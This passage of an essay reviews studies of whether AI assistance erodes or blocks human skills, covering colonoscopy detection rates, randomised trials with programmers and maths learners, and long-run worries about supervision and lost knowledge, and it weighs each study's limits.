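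The best-known medical study includes the earlier scores that the pilot study lacks. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a loss of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly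 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Three months of part-time AI use is very unlikely to have made the doctors in the study by Budzyń and colleagues forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. If so, the study mostly measured doctors not fully using a skill they still had, though its title refers to deskilling.

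The drop may also have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have differed from the old ones. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. But even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had the AI. That difference could be chance, but one would expect it if something besides the AI had changed.

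The drop also depends heavily on a few people. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change small enough to be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women so much more, so a different group of doctors might have produced a different overall result. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

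Two other studies looked for the same loss and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. The Japanese study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

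| Study | Doctors | When they worked unaided | Change in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | On days without AI, within three months of its arrival | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | After the AI had gone | Experienced 28.3% to 27.2%, inexperienced 31.9% to 36.3%, neither significant |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53 | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline, and better doctors improved |

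The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes are comparable with Poland's. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors more likely stopped using a skill than lost it. But the Japanese doctors didn't get worse, even though they, like the Polish doctors, were still using AI for other patients.

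The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors did their last examinations an average of almost two years after joining the trial, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the Japanese result but acknowledges that the study covered a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI system. In the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, a steady detection rate does not guarantee that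 doctors are still examining patients well.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. Given the results from Norway and Japan, that study is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors less able, though it is a good reason to run larger trials.

### Learning with the answers at hand

The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, partly because researchers can randomly assign learners to use it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half also had a chat assistant that could write the full solution.

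In a later quiz taken without AI, the group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. This is 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper reports 17. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. People who used the assistant were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

Nobody in the trial had known Trio beforehand, so the quiz measured never-skilling. Experienced programmers were affected too. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. People whose job is to check AI-written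 code also need to be good at finding errors.

The researchers struggled to stop people using the AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of those told to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. Russell feared that "lazy humans" would overrule a machine that refused to help, and these participants easily got round a refusal.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials, with 1,222 people in all. Brian Christian, whose essay on care appeared in the previous section, co-wrote it. In the first experiment, adults worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI system that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent,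 while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

That experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass that test by asking it for answers. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern.

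People cannot have lost their knowledge of fractions by using a chatbot for a quarter of an hour. The group without AI had just had a good deal of practice, while many in the AI group had been copying answers. The AI group may also have lost patience when the help stopped, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping. The trials therefore measured missed practice and reluctance to try. Participants had little reason to try, since they were paid the same whatever they answered.

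In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the AI model GPT-4 in a more realistic setting, high school mathematics. Liu and colleagues report that students who practised with it later did worse on their own, and that a version designed to guide them through problems reduced the harm but didn't remove it. This is again mainly never-skilling, because the students were still learning the material.

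The most widely discussed study of AI and learning is among the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, those who wrote with ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The effects lingered in the last session, when they wrote without ChatGPT, but only 18 people took part in that session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

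Eighteen people is a very small sample for a claim about lasting effects. In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) wrote that its results "could be interpreted more conservatively". Brain activity is also an indirect measure of ability, and the study mostly recorded people while they weren't using a skill. Someone who lets ChatGPT write an essay has less to think about, so lower brain activity during the task is unsurprising and doesn't show that they have become a worse writer.

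Larger datasets now exist, though they can't show cause as clearly. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an automated tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, and found more mixed results. It looked for a pattern in their practice records that it connects with AI use. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly. This was not the case for users on the rosters of two elite contests, and some newer elite competitors whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern did better without AI. The paper's explanation is that some people use AI to replace practice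 while others use it to practise better, and that contests which ban AI select the second group.

### What seems to preserve a skill

A tutor that holds back answers has the best evidence of any remedy, because Bastani and colleagues tested one in an experiment. It reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The evidence for the other remedies comes mainly from comparing people who chose to use AI in different ways.

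Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
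| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Members of the last group let the machine do the work and still learned a great deal. On these figures, understanding the code took them only four and a half minutes more than handing everything over. But the group had only two members, and people who ask follow-up questions may learn more under any conditions.

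Liu and colleagues' second experiment has the same weakness. People who had asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, and people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, while the comparison group, who had no AI, solved 77 per cent. Both of these last two groups had worked without help, so the 12-point difference between them probably reflects the kind of person who turns down an available AI. The 11-point advantage of hints over answers could have the same cause.

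Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the machine to maintain their skills, but their own results only partly support this. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the broken instruments no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, so it may not prepare pilots for others.

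They also suggest that pilots actively check the automation's work as it goes along. This would cost airlines little, but they doubt whether people can do it, because it is hard to stay focused on a system that seldom fails. Even a more conscientious captain than the Axiom's would probably have stopped listening to a status report that never changed.

Tests without AI might help by giving people a reason to learn. The Codeforces results are consistent with this, though they may show only that such tests identify people who had learned anyway. Tests would also address the problem in Russell's commons, where people stop learning because skill no longer brings rewards.

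### Old skills for new ones

A sceptic could accept all these findings and ask why they matter. People have always dropped old skills when tools made them unnecessary, and usually learned others. Shen and Tamkin give two examples in their introduction. Factory robots moved workers from manual labour to supervision, and accounting software moved accountants from doing sums to working out better tax strategies. The 747 pilots had let their radio navigation skills lapse because their planes no longer required them.

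Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often people still need the old skill. Suppose AI raises a hospital's adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points when doctors use it, roughly the average in a review of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Suppose also that getting used to AI lowers the rate by 6 percentage points when doctors work without it, as in Poland. The hospital then finds more adenomas overall if it uses AI in at least 43 per cent of examinations.

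Budzyń and colleagues suspect that those trials overstated the AI's benefit, because doctors who had got used to it did worse in the unaided examinations used for comparison. If that explains 6 of the 8 points, the real gain is only 2, and the hospital has to use the AI in more than 75 per cent of examinations to benefit overall. A hospital that always used it would still gain, even though its doctors had become worse at working alone.

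Most of the studies above could not have detected a fair trade of this kind. They tested people without the machine, which could reveal the loss of an old skill but not a new skill at using the machine. A programmer who learned little about Trio may have become better at directing an AI system, but Shen and Tamkin's quiz did not test that.

Russell thinks AI is different because it can apply knowledge by itself, whereas earlier tools left people with work that only people could do. Accounting software did the sums, but an accountant still had to know what to do with the result. If a machine can also choose the tax strategy, check it and explain it to the client, the accountant has no obvious next skill to move on to. We can't tell from history whether that will happen, because past machines always left people some work to do.

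When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it are supposed to supervise the machine. In the studies, the pilots were worst at tracking the plane's progress and diagnosing faults, and the programmers' largest gap was in finding errors. Supervisors need these skills, and people seem to learn them partly by doing the work themselves. An employer who wants good supervisors may therefore have to pay people to do some work that a machine could do faster.

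That is a cost, and companies already pay similar ones when they train apprentices or send pilots to simulators. Russell's argument also depends on machines becoming better than people at supervising, so that nobody has a practical reason to pay it. None of the experiments tests this, because in all of them a person still had to take over when the machine was off.

### From fifteen minutes to 700 years

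Most of these studies are very short compared with life on the Axiom. Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for less than fifteen minutes, Shen and Tamkin's for at most 35 minutes, and the Polish doctors for about three months. Extrapolating the results to much longer periods would be a mistake. If the Polish detection rate had kept falling by 6 points every three months, it would have reached zero in 14 months, but the Japanese doctors used AI for three years without any decline. Extending the bone-loss figures from space stations over centuries would be the same mistake.

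Each study also looked at one task, in a society full of people who could still do it. A programmer who learned nothing about Trio could ask a colleague the next day. Civilisation depends on many skills spread across many people, and losing one skill can be harmless if others remain. But AI is entering many kinds of work at once, so the colleague may have used the same assistant and not learned Trio either.

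Some researchers have begun to study teams as well as individuals. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes work by Storey, who uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own software. This could happen even if every member remained a good programmer, and it is closer to Russell's worry than a low quiz score is.

The decline aboard the Axiom also required each generation to pass on less than it knew. If every generation learned 95 per cent of what the previous one knew and added nothing, 28 per cent of the original knowledge would remain after 25 generations. At 99 per cent, 78 per cent would remain. No study has measured the true figure or shown that it is below 100 per cent. The experienced doctors and pilots had learned their jobs before AI was available to help.

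*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of university students, raises the possibility that students who hand their thinking to AI could become less able to do it themselves, and so hand over more. Forster described the same loop in "The Machine Stops." The study did not measure the loop over time, but it found that more senior students were not automatically more careful users.

Better evidence would have to measure learning in large numbers of people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups, while AI companies' records cover huge numbers of people but show what they produce rather than what they have learned. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Regular tests of the general population, like those ARCHES proposed in 2020, could detect such a decline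 if people took them without AI.
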